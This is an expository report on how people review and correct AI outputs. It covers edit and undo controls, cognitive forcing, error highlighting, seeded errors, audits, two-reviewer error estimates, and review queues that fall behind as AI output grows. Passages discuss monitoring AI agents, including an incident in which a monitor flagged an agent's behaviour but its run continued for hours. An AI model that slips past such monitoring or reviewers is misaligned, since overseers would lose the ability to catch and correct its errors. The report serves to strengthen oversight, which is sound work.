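Links can mislead a reviewer when the AI has overlooked something. The assistant searched for the four or ten most relevant pages for each requirement. If the search missed a page with a different payment date, the quote would be genuine but the conclusion could still be wrong. A reviewer who only followed the links would not see the other date. Listing every payment date in the filings, including those that contradict the answer, would reduce this risk.

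### Editing one part or regenerating the whole

Reviewers who find an error can fix it by hand or tell the AI what is wrong and get a new version. Editing by hand leaves the rest unchanged. Regenerating takes less manual work but can introduce errors into parts that were right, so the reviewer has to check them again.

In *OmniScribble*, Trinh, To and Le (2026) observed eight people using AI to turn sketches into animations. The AI first grouped the pen strokes into objects, then planned a path for each object. After each step, users could accept the proposal, edit it or ask for a new one. They accepted 27 of 32 proposals immediately, edited two by hand and asked for new versions of three. Two of those three still needed editing by hand.

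Participants preferred to fix small errors themselves, partly because a new version might spoil the good parts. They asked for a new version when a whole movement was wrong, for instance when an object went in the wrong direction, an error that is easy to describe but tedious to redraw. The typical path took 37 seconds when participants accepted it immediately and 93 seconds when they corrected it, although they corrected only four paths. Some participants tolerated small flaws because fixing them was too much trouble. Such flaws do little harm in a cartoon, but a reviewer of medical records might leave errors in place for the same reason.

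Describing a correction in words still takes work. In the food-diary study by Liu and colleagues, letting the AI rewrite the record halved the clicks but saved only about a fifth of the time. People still had to say what was wrong, wait for the new record and read it. The new version could also change information the user wanted to keep, so the app had a button for viewing the original. Liu and colleagues suggest that future designs could mark the changed fields and let people accept changes one by one.

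Whether an AI repairs an error correctly seems to depend partly on how much the person tells it. In *Say it or AI it* (Li, Guilmet and colleagues, 2025), 16 people corrected dictated sentences in virtual reality without a keyboard. They selected incorrect words by looking at them, then spoke the replacement, had an AI guess it from the rest of the sentence, or switched freely between the two.

| Method | Time with one wrong word | Time with two to four errors | Word error rate after correcting two to four errors |
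|---|---|---|---|
| AI guesses | 18 seconds | 26 seconds | 41% |
| User speaks | 35 seconds | 34 seconds | 17% |
| User can switch | 24 seconds | 40 seconds | 12% |

When a sentence contained several errors, the AI was fastest but left the most mistakes, presumably because it had to infer the speaker's meaning from badly damaged text. The food-diary users, by contrast, had told the AI what was wrong. A newer model might infer the meaning better, but it still couldn't recover a name or number missing from the sentence.

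Participants who could switch between the AI and speech made the fewest errors. When correcting single wrong words, they used only the AI for 74% of sentences, but they gave up on it after an average of 1.3 failures, compared with 2.1 for speech. This suggests that a review screen should offer both methods and make it easy to switch between them.

A screen could also let the reviewer lock the correct parts before asking for a new version. This works for separate paragraphs but not for linked information. If a user changes whole milk to almond milk in a food diary but has locked the calories, the new record will show the wrong calories.

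### Responses between accepting and rejecting

A reviewer who finds one wrong figure in a good report needs more than "Accept" and "Reject" buttons. With only those two, the reviewer has to either accept the error or discard the whole report.

| Response | When it is useful | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flag only | The reviewer sees an error but can't repair it | Nobody deals with the flag |
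| Accept in part | The parts don't depend on one another | An accepted part relies on a rejected one |
| Send back | The fault is widespread but easy to describe | The new version contains new errors |
| Escalate | The decision needs an expert or a manager | The expert gets too many cases to examine them properly |
| Undo | The error comes to light after acceptance | Nobody notices it, or others have already acted on it |

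A flag saves the fixer time if it records where the error is or a reason chosen from a short list. A longer form would bring back the effort that flagging was meant to avoid.

Escalation often depends on reviewers recognising that they are unsure, which they may rarely do. Before their experiment, Worledge and colleagues had law students judge the 188 debt cases using detailed guidelines. The students could answer "Unclear" but did so only 11 times in about 8,400 judgments. Yet pairs of students disagreed in 12% of cases about whether the filings met the requirement on the payment date. An "I'm not sure" button would therefore miss many doubtful cases. For important decisions, the system could also escalate any case in which two reviewers, or the reviewer and the AI, disagree.

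Designers also have to choose what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond. In the default-judgment experiment, each case had a ten-minute limit, after which the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied. In a real queue, this rule would approve work nobody had checked. Leaving such cases open would be safer, but someone would then have to finish them.

### When undo can replace approval

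With an undo control, an AI can act first and people can reverse its mistakes later. None of the experiments above tested this arrangement, but simple arithmetic shows when it makes sense.

Suppose an AI files 1,000 documents and puts 20 in the wrong folder. If staff approve each move in advance, at 15 seconds each, the work takes 250 minutes and they catch 15 of the errors. If they instead undo the mistakes they come across, at two minutes each, reversing the same 15 takes 30 minutes. Undoing is 220 minutes faster and leaves the same five documents misfiled.

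Staff may notice fewer errors in the course of their work than they would while approving moves. If they noticed only ten, undoing them would take 20 minutes and five more documents would stay misfiled. Approving moves in advance would then be better only if each of those five caused more than 46 minutes of trouble, as a missing contract might but a missing lunch menu wouldn't.

Undo can replace approval only if someone notices the error before it does much harm and the reversal restores what was there before. Restoring the earlier state becomes harder as time passes. If colleagues have spent a week adding to a document, returning to last Monday's version would delete their work along with the AI's mistake. A control that reverses only the mistaken change avoids this, unless later changes depend on it.

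Some actions are irreversible even though the software has an undo button. A hospital can delete its copy of a letter it sent to the wrong patient, but the recipient may already have read it. A company can ask for a mistaken payment back, but the recipient may have spent it. Correcting a court record doesn't return the days someone spent in jail. A person has to catch such errors beforehand, as with a coding agent's irreversible actions.

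A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. If the hospital's system holds every letter for an hour, staff can stop one without having to approve each letter. But the delay prevents harm only if someone checks while the letters are held, so holding them overnight when the office is empty doesn't stop a wrong one from going out.

### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to make accepting take more thought. Cognitive forcing means designing a screen so that people have to think about a question themselves before they can follow the AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs. Depending on the design, participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

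The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
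|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced undercorrection, but participants still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people without AI. Forcing barely changed overall accuracy. These averages imply that, when the AI was right, accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

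Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. The more they trusted and liked a system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Their dislike of the forcing designs isn't surprising. A review of more than 100 studies found that people prefer to avoid mental effort, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. Reviewers under pressure could also defeat these designs by entering any first answer just to see the AI's.

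Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, also found that participants judged a case less accurately if they saw a wrong assessment from a supposed AI system before giving their own opinion. The participants judged from witness statements whether defendants were guilty, and the system was wrong about one case. The experiments imitated RisCanvi, a system that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia. RisCanvi shows officials its assessment before they give their own, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

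Later tests of cognitive forcing have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The measures did particularly little for people who don't enjoy demanding thought, who may need the most help.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with a planted error. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the what-if group the most, but neither differed clearly from the group with no questions. The ranking is also doubtful,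 because the assumptions group came first for accuracy in the raw figures but last in the paper's adjusted analysis. Users found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumptions questions, so a company that chose between the two by asking its staff might have picked the worse one.

The extra thought also takes time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk, 2026) compared AI support that recommends an answer with "hypothesis-driven" support, which helps people weigh possible answers themselves. Decisions took 48.5 seconds with hypothesis-driven support and 28.9 seconds with recommendations, but accuracy did not clearly differ.

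A milder form of forcing leaves out part of the AI's explanation so that people have to complete it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 correcting short texts, and found that it reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. But according to research cited in *AI Watchdog*, showing the complete solution works better than showing part of it. As in the maze experiments, making a wrong answer easier to spot may help more than making it harder to accept.

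### Highlighting errors at Accenture

Researchers at MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested a tool that they said added "friction" to the use of AI text. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that business researchers at Accenture each wrote two company summaries from ChatGPT drafts. The tool marked statements that might be false in orange, information missing from the draft in blue, and text that matched the instructions and reliable sources in purple. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024), a commentary by an Accenture executive, reports that 140 people took part.

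| Highlighting | Omissions found | Time compared with no highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | n/a |
| Possible errors and omissions | 54% | No clear difference |
| Possible errors, omissions and matching text | 48% | 43% longer on the first summary, 61% on the second |

People without highlighting also missed more false statements, by 31% on the first summary and 10% on the second. Readers with purple highlights took much longer and found no more omissions, so marking what is probably right seems to have been a poor use of their attention.

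The improvement may have come from easier checking rather than from friction. The blue notes showed people what was missing, which they would otherwise have had to work out by comparing the draft with the instructions. That would explain why detection tripled without a clear increase in time, although with fewer than 50 people per group, a modest increase could easily have gone undetected.

Software and people together produced the highlights. A fully automatic tool would probably raise more false alarms, and false alarms may be why some translators in the QE4PE experiment stopped paying attention to their highlights.

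Participants who saw highlights were no more likely than the others to say they knew what errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Renée Gosline, who led the research at MIT, interprets this as a sign of overconfidence. But the participants' answers may have been accurate, because highlights can help someone find a particular omission without teaching them to find the next one unaided.

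### Whether an edit control creates false confidence

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as predictions of students' test scores, and could use either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Many more chose the model when they could change its forecasts, even if only slightly. The size of the permitted change made little difference.

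These participants made better forecasts as a result, because the model was more accurate than they were. If an AI were worse than its users, the same control could lead them to rely on it when they shouldn't. Participants who could adjust the model were also more likely to believe it was better than they were, although their adjustments didn't improve the model. An edit control might therefore reassure people about errors they haven't found, or that the control doesn't let them fix.

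Evidence that this happens with AI drafts is indirect. In the food-diary study, the typical rating of confidence in the corrected record rose from 3 to 4 out of 5 when people could tell the AI what to change, and trust rose by the same amount. Some of the added confidence may have been justified, because the average calorie error fell from 103 to 72, though errors in protein, carbohydrate and fat didn't clearly change. Liu and colleagues also compared two different food-analysis systems, so the edit control may not explain the higher ratings or the smaller calorie error.

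Making an edit may also reassure reviewers that they have checked the whole draft. This may have happened to the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation who edited a wrong draft but left the error in. A direct test would give people the same wrong drafts with and without an edit control, then compare their confidence and the errors they left. Until someone runs that test, a review system shouldn't treat an edit as proof that the reviewer checked the rest, and it should keep showing any warnings the reviewer hasn't dealt with.

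### Redesigning a document-review queue

The following example uses invented numbers to compare several of these changes. An AI summarises 1,000 contracts a month and gets 100 summaries wrong. The reviewer compares 600 summaries with their contracts, spending four minutes on each, and accepts the other 400 after reading each for half a minute. The reviewer finds 80% of the errors in the 600 summaries and none in the other 400, but lets one in six of the errors found pass because regenerating a summary and checking it again takes ten minutes. One in ten regenerated summaries is still wrong.

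With linked evidence, a comparison takes 2.8 minutes, which is 30% less time and within the range that the law students achieved. Because checking is easier, the reviewer compares 900 summaries instead of 600. With local editing, a repair takes four minutes, and the reviewer successfully repairs every error found. With judging first, the reviewer has to write down the main terms of every contract before seeing the summary, which takes five minutes per contract and exposes 84% of all errors.

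| Design | Errors found | Errors fixed | Errors left | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original queue | 48 | 36 | 64 | 3,000 minutes |
| Local editing | 48 | 48 | 52 | 2,792 minutes |
| Linked evidence | 72 | 54 | 46 | 3,170 minutes |
| Linked evidence and local editing | 72 | 72 | 28 | 2,858 minutes |
| Judging first | 84 | 63 | 37 | 5,700 minutes |

Judging first removes the most errors of any single change, but it nearly doubles the reviewer's time. If it also led the reviewer to spoil even 2% of the 900 correct summaries, that would add 18 errors and cancel much of the benefit. Linked evidence removes 18 errors and adds less than three hours of work, so it is the best single change unless errors are very harmful. Local editing removes 12 errors and saves time.

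Linked evidence and local editing together remove 36 errors, six more than the sum of their separate effects, because easy repairs help more when the reviewer finds more to repair. The reviewer also finishes more than two hours sooner than in the original queue. If the reviewer then also judged first on only the 100 most important contracts, the review would take about four more hours and catch about one more error. That is worthwhile if a mistake in one of those contracts could lead to a lawsuit against the company.

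An undo control would help with the 28 errors that remain. Suppose colleagues later discover half of them, and that tracing and reversing each one takes 30 minutes without a version history but five minutes with one. The history would save them 350 minutes a month, but the 14 undiscovered errors would remain uncorrected.

The ranking depends on where errors get through in the original queue. Here the reviewer never compared 40 of the 100 wrong summaries with their contracts, so making checking easier could reduce errors the most. If the reviewer had already been comparing every summary, linked evidence would have saved time without catching more errors, and local editing would have been the better way to reduce them.

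## Measuring how many errors get past the reviewers

The contract example assumed that someone knew how many errors the reviewer had missed. A real review log doesn't contain that number, because accepting a wrong output leaves the same entry as accepting a right one. The log records how often reviewers accept, edit or override outputs, but these rates depend on both how often the AI errs and how well people check.

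### Two teams with the same edit rate

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 outputs and change 100 of them, and that every repair of a wrong output succeeds.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the AI | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong outputs fixed | 90 | 90 |
| Right outputs changed needlessly | 10 | 10 |
| Edit rate | 10% | 10% |
| Escaped errors | 10 | 210 |

Both teams accept 90% of outputs, but Team B lets through 21 times as many errors, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't measure how many errors get past reviewers. The translation edit rate has the same weakness. A high correction rate doesn't guarantee good oversight either, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining such rates with a close reading of individual cases.

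*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for dividing security work between people and AI, suggests comparing the override rate with the AI's measured error rate. This would expose Team B, which changes 10% of outputs when 30% are wrong, but it would miss a team that changed 30% of outputs but often changed correct ones instead of the errors. An organisation therefore has to measure the undercorrection rate separately. Multiplying that rate by the AI's error rate gives the share of outputs that are wrong and get through, which is 1% for Team A (10% × 10%) and 21% for Team B (30% × 70%).

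Reviewers' own assessments don't reliably show how many errors they miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is an error that someone plants in the review queue to measure how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 130 of 200 seeded errors, their catch rate is 65%. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or 3.4 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true rate is probably between 58% and 72%.

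The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. If the same reviewers found 78 real errors at a catch rate of 65%, there were about 120 in total, and they missed about 42. Allowing for the margin of error on the catch rate, they missed between 31 and 56. This estimate assumes that the seeded errors were as hard to find as the real ones.

Planted errors should be of several kinds. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. A test with only wrong statements would not have revealed this weakness.

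The severity of the missed errors also matters, because a reviewer who misses blatant errors probably isn't looking, whereas one who misses only subtle errors may need better evidence or more expertise. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems found 57–73% of the subtlest planted errors, while the weakest found fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones.

Dividing the seeds into groups makes each result less certain. With 50 seeds of each of four kinds, the margin of error on a 65% catch rate is about 13 percentage points for each kind. The queue also needs outputs known to be correct, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

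### Auditing accepted outputs

Seeded errors test reviewers only on mistakes that someone thought to plant. To find out which errors got through, an organisation has to have an auditor recheck a random sample of accepted outputs. The auditor shouldn't see the reviewer's verdict, since knowing that a colleague approved an output could make its errors harder to see. Mixing in some rejected outputs prevents the auditor from inferring that every output was approved.

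*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes an audit of this kind, though the first reviewer was an automated test. Two people and an AI model reviewed 40 cases that had passed the test and 20 that had failed, without seeing the verdicts. The AI model rejected 9 of the 40 passed cases, for faults such as cut-off answers and invented product features.

A sample of flagged outputs can't replace this audit. In an example from *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026), three AI reviewers recommend 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. The experts haven't read the other 800, so the AI reviewers may have found anywhere from 13% to all of the acceptable papers. Chang and Zhang prove that, without assumptions about the reviewers, only judging some of the unread papers can narrow this range. A random sample of 192 unread papers would estimate the number of acceptable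 papers missed to within 50, with 95% confidence.

An audit's result can depend more on the auditor's standard than on the reviewers. In *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI-written medical notes, the share of notes with a reported error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. To compare audits from year to year, an organisation has to write down its standard and keep to it.

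Corrected outputs also need auditing. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a paper on correcting clinical AI, judges record separately whether the original error remains and whether the correction added a new one.

Repair time needs to be recorded separately from checking time because the two call for different remedies. Software can log when a reviewer opens an output, flags it, starts the repair and finishes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Faster detection would have made little difference. The log separates the two times less precisely when a reviewer keeps checking while making a repair, as many editors do.

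### How many clean audits are enough

An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove there are none. If 0.85% of outputs were wrong, the chance that 352 randomly chosen outputs were all correct would be 0.9915 to the power of 352, or about 5%. An organisation that audits 352 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. The number of error-free outputs needed is roughly three divided by the error rate, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

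Lijo calculates the sample size for an error rate of 0.85% because, in one example of his search model, checking AI drafts stops being worthwhile below that rate. A single error in the sample undermines the claim that the rate is that low, and an audit designed to tolerate one error would need about 560 outputs. Auditors also miss errors. If they catch only 80% of them, finding no errors in 352 outputs supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 1.1%.

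Ruling out a higher error rate takes fewer audits. The AI that drafted Lijo's financial briefs made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1% if the briefs count as independent. Checking every figure was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so 67 audits that found no such errors would have justified skipping the review. This holds only for the same AI model and the same kind of brief.

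Auditing too few cases can increase the total number that people have to review. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a system that could handle transactions alone only after audits had shown it was safe. On one set of transactions, people reviewed 27% of cases in total when the audit rate was 5%, but 23% when it was 10%. On two other sets, low audit rates left people reviewing nearly everything, because there was never enough evidence to automate.

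### Estimating errors from two reviewers

Another way to estimate the number of missed errors is to have two people review the same work independently. Suppose Anna finds 30 errors and Ben finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. Ben found 18 of Anna's 30 errors, or 60%. If he also found 60% of all the errors, there were 24 / 0.6 = 40. Together they found 36, so neither found the other four.

The estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap. Ecologists use the same method to count animals, and *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with introducing it to software inspection. Chapman's version, which corrects for small counts, gives (31 × 25) / 19 − 1 = 39.8 errors. The usual 95% margin is about five errors, so zero to nine errors may have escaped the reviewers.

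The method assumes that Ben is as likely to find an error Anna missed as one she found. This may not hold when both read the same AI draft, because the same sentence could mislead them both. Suppose the draft presents 20 more errors so plausibly that neither of them notices any. Their counts are still 30, 24 and 18, so the estimate is still 40, but there are 60 errors, and 24 escaped.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong AI advice led pathology experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments. Two people can also miss the same fabrication. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court filing that cited non-existent cases. The lawyer who filed it missed them, and so did the trial court, which relied on them in its order.

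Chang and Zhang prove that the estimate is a minimum as long as one reviewer finding an error doesn't make the other less likely to find it. You can't tell from the numbers alone that the estimate is too low. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied the same idea to incomplete logs of an AI agent's actions, where the true count was known. When the logs tended to miss the same hard-to-see actions, the 95% interval contained the true count only 19% of the time, yet was barely wider than when the method worked.

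The estimate can also be too high. If Anna checks mostly figures and Ben mostly wording, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they miss few. Matches are also lost if they describe the same error so differently that nobody recognises it. Missing three of the 18 matches would raise the estimated total from 40 to 48. Having Ben work from the sources before he sees the AI's draft would remove one influence he shares with Anna, but some errors are hard for everyone to find. It is best to treat the estimate of four escaped errors as a minimum and compare it with a random audit.

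### The break-even defect cost

Once an organisation has counted its escaped errors, it can work out whether a faster way of working is worth the extra ones. Lijo's break-even defect cost is the time saved per task divided by the number of extra errors that escape per task. If using an AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, the break-even defect cost is 1,800 minutes divided by three, or ten hours. Using the AI then saves time overall only if an escaped error takes less than ten hours to deal with.

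Lijo also applies the measure to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants worked on a business problem chosen because the AI handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. The GPT-4 group saved 6.8 minutes but gave 13.9 more wrong answers per hundred, so the break-even point was a loss of 49 minutes per extra wrong answer. A client who acts on wrong advice will probably lose more than that.

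The same calculation can compare two review screens, such as one that requires a written reason for every correction and one that doesn't. But small differences in escaped errors take a lot of auditing to measure. If 2% of outputs from one screen and 5% from the other contain an error, auditing about 650 outputs from each measures the difference as three percentage points, plus or minus two. With 18 minutes saved, the break-even point could be anywhere from 360 to 1,800 minutes.

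### A test that changes only the repair cost

None of these measures shows why an error got past a reviewer. Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong values when they had to type the right one, but did not establish whether people checked less or noticed errors and let them pass. A randomized test could distinguish between these explanations.

Reviewers would all see the same outputs, seeded errors and source documents. A repair would take one click for a randomly chosen half of them and five minutes of form-filling for the rest. Reviewers would need to know which kind of repair they had before they started, since the effort they expect may affect how hard they look for errors. The clock should stop during repairs. Otherwise, people with slow repairs would have less time to check the next output, which is also a problem at work but is separate from the effect of expected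 effort.

The software would log which source passages each reviewer opened. After a few randomly chosen decisions, reviewers would also estimate how likely the output was to be wrong. They would receive a small payment for accurate estimates and a promise that their answers would create no further work. A reviewer who accepts an output and then rates it as almost certainly wrong has knowingly let an error pass. The results might look like these, which are invented.

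| What happened to 100 seeded errors | One-click repair | Five-minute repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer never opened the relevant source | 15 | 30 |
| Reviewer opened it but didn't recognise the error | 10 | 12 |
| Reviewer recognised the error but accepted the output | 2 | 13 |
| Reviewer corrected the error | 73 | 45 |

Slow repairs led reviewers to accept 28 more outputs here, 15 because they searched less for errors and 11 because they let through errors they knew about. A third group with a button for flagging errors without fixing them would show whether the button also makes reviewers search harder.

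Lijo's lookup logs allowed this kind of separation for an AI reviewer, but a person can open a page without reading it. Eye tracking can help. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) used it in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* to distinguish targets that people never looked at from those they looked at but failed to identify. The test would also need roughly 1,400 seeded errors per group to detect a rise in undercorrection from 30% to 35%, about the size implied by Beck's regression, and more if decisions by the same reviewer tend to be similar.

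### Seeds that reviewers recognise

Airports have long experience with seeded errors. Many project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage and record how many the screeners catch. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 such images from one airport. They found about a third unrealistic, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a purse, where no attacker would hide it. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the planted images, but if they have learned to spot fakes, they may catch a smaller share of real weapons.

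AI reviewers also find some seeded errors more easily than others. Lijo's caught 89% of the errors that used another company's figure, which left the same number in the brief twice, but only 44–67% of other kinds. Real errors from the past make better seeds. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes experiments by Briand and colleagues for which researchers put back defects that had occurred while the documents were being written or that had come to light later.

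Seeds can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had students search for two rare letters and made one of them more common by adding extra trials, most of which contained it. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other showed no clear change. Seeding wrong figures might therefore make reviewers better at finding wrong figures but no better at finding omissions, and the catch rate would overstate how well they find errors in general. Keeping seeds rare reduces this effect, but if only 1% of outputs contain one, reviewers have to check 20,000 outputs to produce 200 results.

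Reviewers may also work harder if they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues propose seeding flaws in AI agents' work to test the people who oversee it, but warn that this extra effort would probably make the results overstate real detection. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends comparing results with and without an announced audit. A blind audit of ordinary work provides another comparison. If reviewers catch 90% of seeded errors but the audit suggests they fix only half of real ones, the seeds are too easy or the reviewers recognise them.

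### Planting errors in live work

An error planted in live work could cause the harm that the review is supposed to prevent. If a doctor accepts a draft with a planted wrong dose, the draft must not reach the patient. The software should restore the original as soon as the reviewer decides, and someone should test this before planting any errors. Old cases in a separate queue are safer where a decision takes effect immediately or a doctor might phone a patient about a planted finding, even though reviewers will know it is a test.

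Reviewing seeds also takes time from real work. At five minutes each, 200 seeds take almost 17 hours, during which real patients or customers may be waiting. This time is easier to justify for a sample meant to answer a specific question than for permanent surveillance.

Staff should know that the queue contains planted errors, but not where they are, and should see the correct answer after reviewing each one. In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, participants who got such feedback found 75% of the rare letters, while those who didn't found 68%.

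Judging individual reviewers by their scores is more contentious. Under EU rules, airport screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. That may be reasonable for people who look for bombs, but a similar rule would be unfair to reviewers scored on small samples. A reviewer who catches 65% of errors in the long run has about a one-in-eight chance of catching half or fewer of 20 seeded errors. Penalties would also give reviewers a reason to flag anything that might be a test, which would increase overcorrection.

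## Keeping human correction useful when AI produces more than people can read

Good controls and regular audits don't give a review team more hours, so the team can still fall behind as AI output grows. Software projects already have this problem. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor. The projects added 281% more lines of code in the first month, although the gain faded after two months. The paper also cites records from more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily spent 91% more time reviewing each pull request.

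### A fixed team with a growing queue

Suppose a team has 3,000 minutes a week to review AI drafts, and 10% of the drafts contain an error. As in Lijo's search model, when a draft contains an error, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find it. The team divides its checking time equally among the drafts, and each repair takes 20 minutes, which also come out of the 3,000.

| Drafts per week | Minutes available per draft | Errors fixed | Errors that escape | Errors fixed if repairs took no time |
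|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 24 | 6 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 36 | 64 | 45 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 41 | 259 | 54 |

When output grows tenfold, the team fixes 17 more errors a week and lets through 253 more. It can't fix more than about 43 errors a week, however many drafts arrive, because each error takes about 50 minutes to find and another 20 to repair, even if reviewers spend only the first, most productive moments on each draft. If someone else made the repairs, the limit would rise to 60.

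A more accurate AI would not fully make up for the larger number of drafts. If only 1% of the 3,000 drafts were wrong, they would contain 30 errors, as many as the original 300 drafts. But about 25 would go uncaught instead of 6, because the errors would be spread over ten times as many drafts.

### What remains when checking becomes cheap

Automated tests and better evidence can make checking much faster. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort would still grow in proportion to the size of the task. Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. A share ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI can't infer what the person wants. Total human effort is then

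H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)·E,

where the four terms in brackets are the effort per decision of specifying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the work into parts. If checking became free, c_v would be zero and the other three terms would remain. A test can show that an answer is wrong without showing what the person wanted instead.

Liang's simulations suggest that, as agents improve, specifying decisions would be the kind of human effort that lasts longest. When 30% of decisions were novel, an ordinary agent needed 0.84 units of human effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying one decision. The settings imply that 0.49 units went on correction, 0.30 on specification and 0.05 on checking. A more capable agent, which also caught 80% of its own errors, needed 0.36 units. Correction fell to 0.04 units, but specification stayed at 0.30. For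 both agents, a task twice as large took twice the effort.

Liang acknowledges that this proportional growth follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. The model treats decisions as independent, but one instruction, such as "give all doses in milligrams", can settle thousands of them. It also assumes the agent learns nothing during the task. An agent that learned from each answer would need to ask fewer questions, and Liang considers this the most likely way for the argument to fail.

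For some purposes, people also don't need to inspect a fixed share of the output. The error-free audit of 352 random outputs described earlier supports the same limit on the error rate for a million outputs as for ten thousand. But a million outputs could still contain thousands of errors, and the audit wouldn't correct any of them.

### Choosing which cases people see

A team that can't read everything has to decide what to read. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates three ways to choose which cases to review in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. From October 2027, states whose overpayments and underpayments add up to 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's cost, so they have a strong reason to review cases before paying benefits.

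The first method uses a statistical model to rank cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search the riskiest ones. The second uses an AI system to read every case and flag particular discrepancies, such as recorded wages that don't match a payslip. The third combines the two. Reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags. Chohlas-Wood assumed that searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there, and that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time.

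Twenty-seven jurisdictions (states and Washington, D.C.) started at or above 6%. AI flags alone brought 19 of them below 6%, risk ranking brought 25, and the combined method brought 26. Where risk ranking and the combined method both worked, risk ranking typically required about seven times as much spending on review. Much of that difference comes from the assumption that flags are easier to deal with. When ordinary searches also succeeded 80% of the time, the ratio fell to 2.8.

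Chohlas-Wood then varied how often reviewers corrected a flagged error and, separately, how often the AI flagged an error it could detect. The table shows how many jurisdictions got below 6%.

| What varied | Method | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' success in correcting flagged errors | AI flags only | 17 | 19 | 21 |
| | Combined | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| AI's success in flagging detectable errors | AI flags only | 17 | 19 | 21 |
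| | Combined | 25 | 26 | 27 |

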